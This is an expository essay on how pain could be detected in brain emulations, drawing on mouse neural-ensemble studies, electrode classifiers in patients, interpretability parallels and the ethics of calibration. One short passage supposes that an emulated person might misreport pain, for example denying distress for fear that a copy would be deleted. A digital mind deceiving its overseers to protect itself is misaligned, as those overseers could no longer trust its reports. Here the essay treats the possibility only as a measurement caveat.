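The basolateral amygdala is part of the amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain that is involved in fear and other emotions. In rare cases, people with damage to the basolateral amygdala can detect a painful stimulus and distinguish it from others, but they don't find it unpleasant or try to avoid it. Damage to the somatosensory cortex can instead make pain harder to locate and describe, but no less unpleasant.

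In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019) recorded individual amygdala neurons in freely moving mice. They gave the mice a gene that makes neurons glow when calcium enters them, which happens when they fire, and recorded the glow with a tiny microscope on each mouse's head. The team pricked the left hind paw with a pin or applied a drop of very hot or very cold liquid. They recorded nine mice over three or four sessions each, with about 117 active neurons per session and 3,397 in total.

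Heat, cold and pinpricks each activated 13% to 15% of the neurons, and 24% responded to at least one of the three. The team calls these cells the nociceptive ensemble. Most of them also responded to other stimuli, such as a light touch, sugar water, a bad smell, a loud noise or an electric shock. Only 6% of all the neurons responded to noxious stimuli and nothing else the team tried.

Because of this overlap, activity in a single cell would usually be ambiguous, but the pattern across many cells was more informative. The researchers trained a decoder to choose among nine conditions, labeled by stimulus, and it distinguished noxious stimuli from other unpleasant ones with high accuracy. The share of the ensemble that was active also correlated with how sharply the mouse tried to escape (0.54 in normal mice).

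#### Silencing the cells

The team then used genetically modified mice to test whether the cells affected behavior. A drug given around the time of a series of pinpricks caused neurons that were active at that time to produce an artificial receptor. A second drug could later silence these neurons by acting on the receptor.

With these cells silenced, the mice pulled their paws away from a pin as readily as before, but they spent less time tending the paw and trying to escape. The same was true of heat and cold. Each group had 14 mice. The team also put some mice on a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Mice whose cells still worked soon learned to stay near the middle, while mice with silenced cells visited the ends more often and stayed there longer.

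The simplest interpretation is that the mice noticed the stimulus but minded it less. Poor learning might explain their behavior on the track, because the basolateral amygdala also helps animals learn what to avoid. But a mouse doesn't need to learn to tend a sore paw, and mice with silenced cells learned to prefer sugar water normally. They were also about as anxious as other mice in a standard maze test. It is less clear which cells were responsible, because the drug silenced both cells specific to noxious stimuli and cells that responded to other things.

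Corder and colleagues also followed 13 mice after damaging the sciatic nerve, which runs down the leg. Such damage can make light touch painful. The ensemble's response to light touch grew by 291% in the injured mice and shrank by 38% in four uninjured mice. Silencing the cells that now responded to touch reduced tending and escape, but the mice still withdrew the paw too easily. When injured mice could choose between a neutral floor and a cold one, those with the cells silenced showed almost no preference, while the others strongly avoided the cold.

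The injury did not significantly increase the ensemble's activity when nothing was touching the mouse. A laboratory that monitored these cells in an emulation might therefore detect pain caused by a touch but miss a constant ache. Low activity in the amygdala doesn't rule out suffering in a person either, since the patient who had lost much of the amygdala on both sides still felt pain.

Activity elsewhere in the amygdala can be misleading because the central amygdala can either increase or reduce pain, according to the review *Pain Perception and Modulation*. Even within the basolateral amygdala, a signal's source may matter. Meng, Yue and colleagues attribute the sensory and aversive parts of pain to different inputs in *Distinct basolateral amygdala excitatory inputs mediate the somatosensory and aversive-affective components* (2022). An emulation would show which neurons sent each signal,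 but a voxel several millimeters wide would blend the signals.

### Cortical cells that respond to opioids

Gregory Corder's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania has since studied the anterior cingulate cortex to find a better measure of pain than the usual reflex tests, and published its results in 2026. Yttri, a behavior specialist who worked on the study, told Carnegie Mellon University that reflex tests are artificial because people with chronic pain show their pain by walking differently, moving slowly or rubbing a sore shoulder.

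The researchers therefore trained software to estimate pain from patterns in the natural behavior of freely moving mice. They combined these estimates with brain imaging, genetic profiles of the cells and experiments that altered the cells' activity. According to Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Non-Addictive Pain Relief*, this work identified a precise population of opioid-sensitive neurons that is necessary for morphine to make pain less unpleasant.

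The team then designed a gene therapy that imitates morphine's effect on this circuit. Penn Medicine reports that the therapy gave mice lasting pain relief without affecting normal sensation or triggering the reward pathways that can lead to addiction. The result is similar to the amygdala result, but this circuit is in a region where the NPS has some of its important weights.

Several minutes of natural behavior are probably a better guide to how a mouse feels than one twitch of a paw. But the label still comes from behavior, and someone has to decide which movements are signs of pain. Researchers can check which movements become less common after a painkiller, but this can mislead because morphine also changes how mice move for reasons unrelated to pain.

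These neurons would be a risky choice for testing a virtual painkiller. A laboratory would probably simulate morphine by making neurons with opioid receptors less active. If it also used their activity as its pain marker, the marker would fall whether or not the emulation felt better. The laboratory would have to look for a change in other cells or in the emulation's behavior.

### Brainstem cells in lasting pain

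The lateral parabrachial nucleus is a brainstem relay that receives nociceptive signals from the spinal cord. In a mouse it contains only a few thousand neurons. A 2025 study by J. Nicholas Betley's laboratory at Penn and its collaborators examined the neurons there that carry the Y1 receptor, which responds to the signaling molecule neuropeptide Y. Like the amygdala study, it used calcium imaging.

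The Y1 neurons responded briefly to acute pain but kept firing steadily during lasting pain, according to Penn Today. When a mouse was hungry, thirsty or afraid, other neurons released neuropeptide Y, which quieted the Y1 neurons. This made the lasting pain less disruptive, so a starving animal could still look for food despite an injury.

Vitone (2025), in *Nature's Own 'Off Switch' for Chronic Pain*, describes University of Pittsburgh tests of this switch in which mice with a nerve injury stopped overreacting to light touch and harmless drops of cold liquid. Vitone also writes that hunger, thirst and fear activated the Y1 neurons, which conflicts with Penn's account. Penn's account is more plausible because neuropeptide Y usually inhibits cells that carry the Y1 receptor.

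Betley has proposed using the activity of these neurons as a biomarker for chronic pain. It might help detect a constant ache that the amygdala ensemble would miss. But Penn Today reports that the activity continued after outward signs of pain had faded. The mice may still have been in pain without showing it, or the neurons may have stayed active after the pain had gone. Behavior can't settle which is true, because it is one of the two measures in conflict.

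Arousal could also explain activity in this nucleus. *Sex differences in the role of parabrachial in nociception and pain* found that parabrachial activity in awake mice correlated with pupil size, a measure of arousal, during noxious stimulation. The neural activity changed before pupil size did, so it may help cause the arousal. The Y1 neurons might behave differently from the nucleus as a whole, but a laboratory would need to test them with an alarming but painless stimulus to find out.

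Nearby neurons have different roles:

- Neurons that express the gene Calca affect whether chronic pain develops at all. In a University of Washington thesis, Condon found that chronic pain neither appeared nor persisted in mice when these cells could not release their neurotransmitter. Stimulating them was enough to produce it.
- Neurons that express the gene Brs3 hardly react to heat in healthy mice but respond strongly after inflammation or a nerve injury, according to *Parabrachial bombesin receptor subtype 3 neurons facilitate heat hypersensitivity in persistent pain* (2026).
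- Farther down the brainstem, some neurons that project to the spinal cord help to drive chronic pain. Stanford University's *Newly identified chronic pain circuit offers pathways to new treatments* reports that silencing them eased chronic pain in mice and preserved responses to acute pain.

An emulation that recorded only total brainstem activity would mix all of these together. One that identified the cells could show, for example, that the Brs3 neurons had begun responding to heat, which would suggest the oversensitivity that follows an injury.

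### Electrodes in four patients

Unlike mice, patients with implanted electrodes can rate their pain. In *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers*, Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues (2023) studied four people whose chronic pain had resisted treatment. Three had pain caused by a stroke, and the fourth had phantom limb pain. Surgeons implanted electrodes in the anterior cingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that helps evaluate rewards and punishments.

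At home, the patients rated their pain several times a day for three to six months. With many of the ratings, they also recorded about 30 seconds of brain activity as local field potentials, which are voltages measured by the electrodes. The researchers calculated the signal's strength in several frequency bands for each recording, then trained a separate classifier for each patient to tell whether the pain was above or below that patient's median.

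| Patient | Recordings with a pain rating | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 137 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 234 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 452 | 0.80 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-pain recording scores higher than a randomly chosen low-pain one, so 0.5 is what guessing would give. For each patient, the table gives the best of several models that used different electrodes, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. Patient 1's result is the least certain because only one of the three models was significant. But when the team trained on the first 70% of the recordings and tested on the rest, the AUC was near 0.9 in the other three patients. This test is stricter because the pattern had to hold over time.

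The classifiers could not estimate exactly how intense the pain was. Their predictions of the zero-to-ten rating explained at most 10% of its variation and were sometimes worse than always guessing the average. Because the average rating was 7.8, a classifier could correctly label a recording as "low" pain while the patient was in severe pain. Like the forced-choice tests of the NPS, these classifiers compare one state with another and can't show that someone is free of pain.

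#### One kind of pain and another

Shirvalkar and colleagues also heated the patients' skin to see whether the electrodes could detect short-lived pain. The electrodes detected it in only two of the four patients, and only on the side of the body with chronic pain. The AUC was about 0.74 in both, but it came from 13 trials in one patient and 20 in the other. The team tried several models and the results were barely significant (p = 0.045 and 0.037), so they may be due to chance.

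A classifier trained on chronic pain worked for heat pain in only one patient. Chronic pain was mostly associated with changes in the orbitofrontal cortex that lasted several seconds, while heat pain was associated with brief bursts, more often in the anterior cingulate. There may therefore be no single electrical marker of pain, even within one person.

The researchers acknowledge that the classifiers might be detecting arousal or attention instead of pain. They suggest that arousal may be part of pain, since pain evolved to alert the body to damage. That may be true, but it doesn't help distinguish pain from excitement or fear.

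#### Larger groups and treatment

Other studies cover more of the brain. In *Characterization of spatiotemporal dynamics of binary and graded tonic pain in humans* (2023), Caston, Smith and colleagues recorded from 16 brain regions in 20 patients while applying sustained heat to the hand. Electrode locations vary between patients, so even a study this large has recordings of any one region from only a few people.

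*Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, a follow-up to the four-patient study, used the signals to control treatment. Six patients spent ten days in hospital while doctors searched for places where electrical stimulation relieved their pain, and five got enough relief to receive permanent implants. The researchers trained a pain marker for each patient and programmed the implant to adjust the stimulation in response. In a double-blind trial, the treatment worked better than a sham, and the benefit lasted up to three and a half years.

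This shows that the markers are useful, but not that the activity they measure causes pain. The stimulation might have worked just as well on a fixed schedule. A better test would compare stimulation triggered by the markers with the same amount of stimulation at unrelated times.

### Comparison with the blood-based signature

The table compares these markers with the NPS on whether changing them changes pain, whether they separate unpleasantness from intensity, and whether they work across people.

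| Marker | Evidence that it is causal | Unpleasantness separate from intensity | Works across individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPS | None so far | No | Same weights for everyone |
| Amygdala ensemble | Silencing reduces tending and escape | Probably | Same method, different cells |
| Opioid-sensitive cingulate neurons | Gene therapy relieves pain | Probably | Same type of cell |
| Y1 brainstem neurons | Quieting them reduces oversensitivity | Unclear | Same type of cell |
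| Electrodes in patients | None for the marker itself | Weak evidence from two patients | Separate classifier for each person |

The mouse studies have by far the best evidence of causation. But silencing cells can only show that they are necessary for a behavior, not that their activity would be enough for pain in a brain where other parts were missing or wrong. Corder and colleagues say that the amygdala ensemble can't account for the whole experience of pain, and suggest that it passes information about unpleasantness to other regions.

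The evidence on unpleasantness is weaker than it looks, because the amygdala study used the mice's reflexes to measure the sensory side of pain, and the spinal cord can produce withdrawal without the brain. If silencing the cells had made the pain feel less intense as well as less unpleasant, the mice might have behaved the same way. The people with amygdala damage are better evidence on this point because they could describe what they felt.

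Two of the patients with electrodes rated unpleasantness and intensity separately. Among models that used a single region, those using the anterior cingulate predicted unpleasantness best (AUCs of 0.69 and 0.84), which fits the region's known role in emotion. This evidence would be more convincing if anterior cingulate activity still predicted unpleasantness when intensity stayed the same.

The NPS is easier to apply across individuals because its weights need no training data from a new person. The amygdala ensemble can't have fixed weights like these, because no cell in one mouse has an exact counterpart in another. Researchers have to find the cells again in each animal by applying a noxious stimulus and seeing which neurons respond. The silencing experiments suggest that this method is reliable, since silencing the cells it identified had similar effects in different mice.

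Researchers could use the same method on an emulated mouse, but they would need to repeat it if the emulation could learn. In the living mice, the ensemble included 24% of neurons in a typical session, but only 11% of the neurons followed across days kept responding to noxious stimuli for more than a week.

### What an emulation would have to include

The amygdala marker would be the easiest to apply without a forward model. A laboratory could take these steps:

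1. Simulate a pinprick, heat and cold, and list the neurons in the basolateral amygdala that respond.
2. Simulate touch, loud noise, bad smells and pleasant tastes, and train a decoder to distinguish the patterns of activity.
3. Run the condition of interest and see which pattern it most resembles.

The laboratory would need to locate the basolateral amygdala and identify its principal neurons, the excitatory cells recorded in the mouse study. It could probably tell these from inhibitory neurons by their shape and connections. It could also check gene activity, because the nociceptive cells in the living mice expressed Rspo2, a marker of neurons that respond to unpleasant things. The decoder could work directly on spikes. Converting them to calcium signals would be useful only for comparing the emulation with recordings from real mice.

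The other cell markers need more molecular detail. To use the Y1 neurons, a laboratory would have to know which cells carried the Y1 receptor. Neither an ordinary wiring map nor the cells' positions would show this, because Betley's team found them scattered across many other cell types. The emulation would also need to simulate neuropeptide Y, or hunger and fear could not quiet the neurons as they do in a living mouse. The cingulate marker would similarly require a map of opioid receptors.

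The electrode markers need a forward model, but of voltage instead of blood flow. In a simple version, the voltage at an electrode is:

φ = (1 / 4πσ) × Σ Iₙ / dₙ

Here Iₙ is the current that flows out of a cell at point n (negative if it flows in), dₙ is the distance from that point to the electrode, and σ is the conductivity of the tissue, about 0.3 siemens per meter. If one nanoampere enters a neuron 0.2 millimeters from the electrode and leaves it 0.1 millimeters from the electrode, the voltage is about 1.3 microvolts. The voltage at a real electrode is the sum of a great many such contributions.

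This calculation has fewer uncertain constants than the blood model, but it depends on the shapes of the neurons. The same amount of current enters and leaves each cell, so if a model treats a neuron as a single point, the two cancel and the calculated voltage is zero. Both the Digital Brain and Eon's virtual fly use point neurons. Researchers can still estimate the voltage from synaptic currents, but an emulation that included each cell's branches would allow a more direct calculation.

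An electrode marker would be most useful for an emulation of someone who had lived with the implant. The laboratory could calculate the voltage at the original electrode positions and apply the classifier trained on that person's ratings. For a patient like those in the 2023 study, however, the classifier would only indicate whether the pain was above or below a median of roughly 8 out of 10.

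## What complete access to an emulation adds, and what it cannot supply

Corder and colleagues recorded about 117 neurons per session when they found the amygdala cells that respond to noxious stimuli. In an emulation, they could have recorded every neuron in the brain at every moment. That access should help researchers find a better marker of pain than any now available, and it makes the blood signal seem needlessly indirect.

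### Why the spikes contain at least as much as the scan

A laboratory that computes a BOLD signal from an emulation's spikes can't add anything about pain that the spikes lacked. Let P be whether the emulation is in pain, S its spikes and B the computed BOLD signal. Pain can affect B only through S, so the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, applies:

I(P; B) ≤ I(P; S)

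Mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of all runs are painful, the uncertainty about whether a given run is painful is one bit. A classifier that used only the BOLD signal and was right for 90% of painful runs and 90% of painless ones would provide about 0.53 bits. The spikes must therefore contain at least that much, and they may contain the whole bit.

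*Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) describes information loss as different messages converging on the same message. In Fudan's Digital Brain, many spike patterns converge on the same voxel average, and no later step, including applying the NPS weights, can recover which pattern produced it.

The theorem covers only a signal that the laboratory computes from the spikes alone. In a living brain, norepinephrine also acts on blood vessels, so a real scan might contain information about pain that a recording of spikes would miss. If an emulation included norepinephrine, its BOLD signal could also contain information that its spikes lack, but the laboratory could read the norepinephrine too.

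Information can be present without anyone being able to use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define usable information relative to the observer's computing power and show that processing can create it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of a strong pseudorandom number generator, whose output looks random to anyone with realistic computing power who lacks the key. The spikes might likewise contain a perfect marker of pain that nobody could extract. Averaging over a voxel discards information, but it can also make a weak, widespread pattern easier to find, so the NPS might do better than a badly trained marker that uses data from every cell.

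### What copying and editing allow

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons why artificial neural networks are easier to study than brains, and most would apply to an emulation. Researchers can record every neuron's response to any number of stimuli. They know the strength of every connection, can silence any neuron or force it to fire, and can study exactly the same neurons as other researchers.

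Researchers have studied neurons one by one in a well-known image-recognition network, but an emulation would have too many for that. Many image-recognition networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so early vision in that network involves only about 1,000 distinct neurons. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million.

Copying an emulation would allow a comparison impossible in a living animal. A laboratory could save the emulation's state, start two copies from it and prick the simulated paw of only one. The copies would have the same memories, mood and level of arousal up to that moment. If the program also used the same random numbers in both, every later difference would result from the pinprick.

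The laboratory could then silence suspected pain cells in the copy that received the pinprick and force the same cells to fire in the other copy. Silencing the cells would test whether they are necessary for the animal's reaction, as the amygdala experiments did, and forcing them to fire would test whether their activity is enough to produce it.

A thousand copies of one mouse still represent only one animal, so a marker that worked in all of them might depend on a quirk of that mouse's wiring.

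### Finding a marker requires labels

Eon's virtual fly makes neural activity measurable, but a laboratory would still have to know which activity goes with suffering. *The Mousing Problem* (2026) is therefore too optimistic when it argues that such emulations move digital suffering from philosophy to empirical measurement. The paper's evidence about suffering comes from experiments on living, genetically modified mice.

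Without enough labels, a search through billions of neurons will turn up false markers of pain. Suppose a laboratory runs an emulation 20 times, ten with a painful stimulus and ten without, and looks for neurons that fire more in every run of one group than in any run of the other. A neuron unrelated to pain has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of doing this. The table shows how many false markers to expect, including pairs of neurons whose difference in firing separates the two groups.

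| Labeled runs | Mouse, single neurons | Mouse, pairs | Human, single neurons | Human, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 760 | 27 billion | 930,000 | 40 quadrillion |
| 40 | 0.001 | 36,000 | 1.2 | 54 billion |
| 60 | Almost none | 0.04 | Almost none | 63,000 |

Classifiers usually combine far more than two neurons, so they can fit almost any set of labels by chance. Testing them on new runs exposes most of these chance fits. A classifier that relies on neurons responding to arousal or movement can still pass, because the activity of those neurons also differs between painful and painless runs.

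Slow drift can also create false correlations. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, compared recordings of about 40,000 mouse neurons with Bitcoin and Ethereum prices at the time. About 70% of the neurons correlated significantly with the prices. Firing rates and prices both drift, and two drifting quantities often appear related by chance. With an emulation, the laboratory can easily address this problem by starting every run from the same saved state.

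*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns of a similar problem in artificial networks. Its title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it pictures of people. Using standard statistics, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. Common methods for interpreting artificial networks can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A laboratory could check for this problem by scrambling an emulation's connections and repeating the search for pain cells. If the scrambled brain also appeared to have them, the original finding would be weak evidence that the intact emulation does.

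#### Asking an emulated person

The best labels would probably come from an emulated person who could talk and rate their pain, as the volunteers did for the NPS. Asking people about their pain draws their attention to it and may change how it feels. Copying the emulation would solve this old problem, because the laboratory could pause the run, question a copy and let the original continue undisturbed.

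Researchers could also compare the emulation's pain ratings with those the person gave while alive. If the person rated heat at 47 °C as 7 out of 10 and the emulation rates it as 3, the copying has altered either the pain or the way the emulation reports it. A match would be good evidence that the emulation processes pain as the person did. It would be weaker evidence of feeling, because the simulated neurons would produce the same ratings whether or not they produced an experience. Strictly speaking, a marker trained on these ratings would predict what the emulation will report.

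The emulation might also have reasons to mislead. It may exaggerate if a high pain rating ends the experiment, or say that it is fine if it fears that the laboratory will delete a distressed copy.

#### Watching an emulated animal

An emulated mouse would need a virtual body to behave, and its movements might reflect the body's controllers more than its brain, as with Eon's fly. The mouse's choices would be better labels than its movements. For example, an injured mouse might prefer a chamber where it had received a virtual painkiller.

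The laboratory could repeat the chamber test from the same saved state with the chambers swapped, to check that the mouse wasn't just drawn to one side. But the test requires an emulation that can learn, and Eon's fly and the Digital Brain can't.

#### Using the old signature as a teacher

A laboratory could use the NPS to generate labels instead of relying on reports and behavior. It would compute the BOLD signal for each run, calculate the NPS response, and train a new marker to predict that response directly from the spikes. An emulation could supply millions of labels this way.

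The blood equations and the NPS are both fixed calculations, so the spikes completely determine each label. A flexible marker trained on enough runs would reproduce the NPS response exactly, including its mistakes. Finger tapping produces a high NPS response in people, so the new marker would probably classify simulated finger tapping as painful. Any errors in the blood-flow constants would also affect its results.

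The new marker could improve on the NPS only if something kept it from matching the NPS so closely. For example, the laboratory might restrict its input to the basolateral amygdala, whose activity may not track finger movements well enough to reproduce that mistake. If the two markers then gave different results, the laboratory would still need reports or behavior to find out which was right.

### The chip that neuroscientists could not explain

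In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how useful complete access is by studying a computer chip as if it were a brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, the type of processor used in the Apple I and early Atari game consoles. Other researchers had photographed it under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation that gives the state of every one. Jonas and Kording treated starting up each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as a "behavior" of the chip.

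Engineers already know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries out an operation such as adding two numbers, and stores the result. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods from neuroscience would reveal this organization.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors were each necessary for only one game | Transistors do simple operations and aren't specific to games |
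| Compare each transistor's activity with screen brightness | A few transistors followed the brightness of the latest pixel closely | The examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each region, as BOLD does | Regions had their own rhythms, much like those in brains | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation |
| Test whether one region's activity predicts another's | Some real influences appeared, but the method missed one in Pitfall | The missed influence is obvious from the chip's design |
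| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about the processing |

The methods found real structure in the chip but missed the organization that engineers know it has. This is discouraging because the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, with only one kind of transistor, no randomness, and perfect measurements. Jonas and Kording don't dismiss wiring maps, since their simulation depended on them, but they conclude that more data won't produce understanding unless the methods improve.

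The first row of the table illustrates a risk for pain research. A cell that an emulated mouse needs to tend its paw could be like one of the 186 transistors, needed for that one behavior but with no special connection to pain.

But a marker can be useful without explaining how a brain works. A classifier trained on the chip's activity could probably tell which of the three games was starting, although Jonas and Kording didn't try this. It would be much less useful for recognizing a fourth game. Similarly, a marker trained on pinpricks might work well for pinpricks but fail for grief, or for a form of distress that occurs only in damaged emulations.

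#### Replies to the chip study

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* calls the comparison "a bit strawman-y", because neuroscientists have learned suggestive things by probing real brains. The pain studies partly support this reply. When Corder and colleagues silenced amygdala cells, the mice tended their paws less but still withdrew them, which is a more specific result than finding that a game no longer starts.

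Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* argues that the chip study left out a powerful method, stimulating small groups of transistors and observing what they do. Someone who controlled the voltages on a single transistor would soon learn how it works. They could then study a handful of transistors, recognize the basic logic gates, and work up to a circuit that adds numbers. An emulation would allow the same approach with neurons, but Benster doubts whether a brain divides into modules that can be built up this way.

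Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, examined the method of disabling one part at a time. They used a small artificial network that played Space Invaders and scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing all of neuron 0 hardly affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut.

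They then disabled many combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's Shapley value. This is the average change in the score when the neuron is added to those already working, taken over every possible order of adding them. Neuron 0 was the most important in the network by this measure.

The same problem could easily arise with pain. Suppose either of two groups of cells is enough to make an emulated mouse tend its paw. Silencing one group changes nothing, so a laboratory that tested them separately would conclude that neither matters. Shapley values correctly assign one half to each group, because whichever group is added first gets all the credit, and each is first in half of the possible orders.

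Thirty groups of cells have more than a billion combinations, so researchers have to test a sample of them. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orderings, which for 30 groups would take up to about 30,000 runs.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering as producing a summary that is both faithful and compact. A faithful summary has to preserve how a circuit computes its output as well as the output itself. A complete emulation might be perfectly faithful, but it isn't a summary, and the extremely compact NPS ignores how the activity arises. A good account of pain would need to be more compact than the emulation while including the mechanism that the NPS leaves out.

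### Access, Monitor, Prevent

In 2022, the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley proposed a way around the shortage of labels. If a digital brain works exactly like a human one, they argue, its experiences are probably similar too, so whatever indicates suffering in people should also indicate it in the digital brain. Under their strategy, called Access, Monitor, Prevent, engineers would create only digital minds that pass a test of similarity to humans, monitor their internal states, and keep them out of states that accompany suffering in people.

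The test asks whether a gradual series of replacements could turn a normally functioning person into the digital system without changing how the brain functions. Nobody has to carry out the replacements, as long as the laws of nature allow them. The reasoning comes from David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument:

1. A person looks at a red apple while engineers replace parts of their brain, no more than a tenth at a time, with chips that do exactly what the neurons did.
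2. Suppose the finished digital brain has a very different experience and sees the apple as green.
3. The experience must then have changed at some point in the series. If engineers installed a switch there between the neurons and the chips, they could flip the experience from red to green and back.
4. Because the chips do the same job as the neurons, the person would notice nothing and would keep saying that the apple looks red.
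5. It is hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change, so the digital brain's experience probably isn't very different.

If the digital brain felt no pain when the person would have felt agony, switching between the biological and digital brains could turn the agony on and off while the person went on complaining of steady, unbearable pain.

Saad and Bradley conclude that if the digital brain is conscious, its experiences are probably similar to the person's. This doesn't prove that it is conscious, but it would be enough for preventing suffering, because a system that feels nothing doesn't suffer. They accept that the argument can't rule out small differences. A critic might add that ten small changes could amount to a large one, even if no single switch produced a change that the person would be sure to notice.

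The argument gives a reason to think that the same neural activity goes with the same pain, which no number of unlabeled maps could establish. Laboratories could then use pain labels from living people for the emulation too. A cell-level marker that worked in people could apply directly to the emulation, without simulating blood flow.

#### What happens if the emulation is imperfect

The chips in the argument copy the neurons' function perfectly, and a real emulation would not. If it left out norepinephrine, for example, the person would probably become less alert as more neurons were replaced, and might say so. Because their function would have changed, their experience could have changed too, and we can't tell from the argument how or by how much. Misplaced connections and weak inhibitory synapses raise the same problem.

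A nearly perfect emulation may deserve nearly as much confidence as a perfect one, but that is a separate claim. Saad and Bradley consider relaxed tests, which require the function to match only in broad outline or only in certain situations. They warn against relaxing them too far, since at a coarse enough level even a laptop matches a person.

A laboratory could test whether an emulation's ratings, reaction times and neural activity match the original person's in response to heat between 41 and 49 °C. If they did, human pain markers might be fairly trustworthy within that range. The match would provide much less support for using the markers to detect chronic pain, or distress at learning that one is an emulation.

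An emulated mouse would fail the original test because it doesn't correspond to a human, and Saad and Bradley leave animals for future work. Extending the argument to mice could show at most that the emulation feels roughly what a living mouse feels, and researchers would still have to decide what that is.

The proposal also conflicts with one of the precautions Sandberg suggested, leaving the pain systems out of an emulation. Such an emulation would fail Saad and Bradley's original test because no normal human brain works that way. It might well suffer less, but the argument couldn't confirm that.

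### Could the right computation feel nothing?

John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that running a program is enough to create a mind, pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. On his view, brains cause experience through their particular biology, so simulating pain does not produce pain. Those who disagree reply that simulating some things does produce the real thing. A simulated calculator, for example, really adds numbers. The dispute is partly about whether pain is like addition in this respect.

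Searle also rejected the assumption behind the dancing qualia argument. He thought that, as chips replaced neurons, a person's experience might shrink while their voice, now outside their control, went on describing everything as normal. Saad and Bradley consider such a split between experience and behavior implausible, but no measurement of the person's behavior could rule it out.

Integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. It holds that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and Christof Koch have argued that a conventional computer would experience almost nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain. The same emulation might be conscious on hardware with physical connections like a brain's.

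If they are right, access to the simulated neurons would not show whether the emulation feels pain, because it could produce identical spikes, reports and signature responses on both machines and feel pain on only one. The laboratory would have to examine the hardware instead. Saad and Bradley acknowledge that their argument conflicts with this theory, and count the conflict as a further reason to reject the theory.

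*An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* is right that a correlation between brain activity and experience doesn't by itself show that one produces the other. It also makes the more radical suggestion that even a living brain might not produce experience, and that conscious states might instead appear through the brain, much as a program written by someone else runs on a computer. It cites the difficulty of explaining the microprocessor as support. The comparison is weak, because a program has to be stored somewhere in the machine, and someone with access to the memory could read it.

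A laboratory could still measure whether an emulation processes pain as a person does, because these objections concern what it should infer from a match. Sandberg meant his principle of caution for this kind of uncertainty.

### The cost of calibration

Testing whether a marker detects pain normally requires producing pain and checking whether the marker responds. If the marker detects pain in all of 59 independent painful runs, a laboratory can be 95% confident that the marker misses fewer than 5% of such cases. Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1% would take 299 painful runs without a miss. Testing combinations of cells could take tens of thousands of runs.

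*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists "reduced moral murkiness" among the benefits of working on artificial networks, because its author doesn't have to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of each experiment. An emulation would remove this benefit. One of the essay's favored methods finds what an artificial neuron detects by starting with random noise and adjusting it until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. Using this method on a suspected pain cell in an emulation would be alarming, because it would amount to searching for the most painful stimulus.

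Because emulations can be sped up and copied, a laboratory could create more pain in an afternoon than it ever could with living mice, and no animal would cry out. Nobody knows whether running exactly the same ten painful seconds twice causes twice as much suffering, but a laboratory can often avoid repeating a run by saving its spikes. If 70 million mouse neurons fire five times a second, ten seconds of activity takes up only about 28 gigabytes at eight bytes per spike. Researchers could then analyze one painful run for years and would need new runs only to test interventions.

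Researchers could do much of the work without causing any pain in an emulation. Jonas and Kording recommend trying out methods on microprocessors, where the right answer is already known, and small game-playing networks would serve the same purpose. Researchers can also measure a marker's false alarms with harmless warmth, finger tapping and loud but tolerable sounds. If the marker responds to these, there is no reason to test it on pain. The first painful tests could use recordings from living volunteers who agreed to take part and could stop at any time.

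Researchers can get labelled data from an emulation that is already in pain by relieving the pain. A copy of someone with chronic back pain might wake up hurting, and the laboratory could give it a virtual painkiller and see whether the marker falls along with the reported pain. This would test the marker while making the emulation better off. If the laboratory created the emulation just for the experiment, however, it would have to count the original pain as a harm of the experiment.

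Saad and Bradley describe modifications that would make emulations suffer less. One compresses the scale of unpleasantness, so that the most harmful stimuli cause only mild pain but the order from least to most painful stays the same. A forced-choice test could still check whether a marker gets the order right. Another imitates pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. A laboratory might be able to use an emulation modified this way to calibrate a marker of pain intensity, but not one of suffering. Both modifications would make the emulation less like the person it came from, so a marker that worked in it might not work in an unmodified copy.

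Saad and Bradley also consider permitting some suffering, but only if the emulation's life is worth living overall and the suffering benefits both the emulation and the wider world in some way. Letting an emulated person choose the temperature and stop at any time could make such an experiment fairer. But few people would then choose severe pain, so the marker would remain least tested on the kind of pain it is most important to detect.
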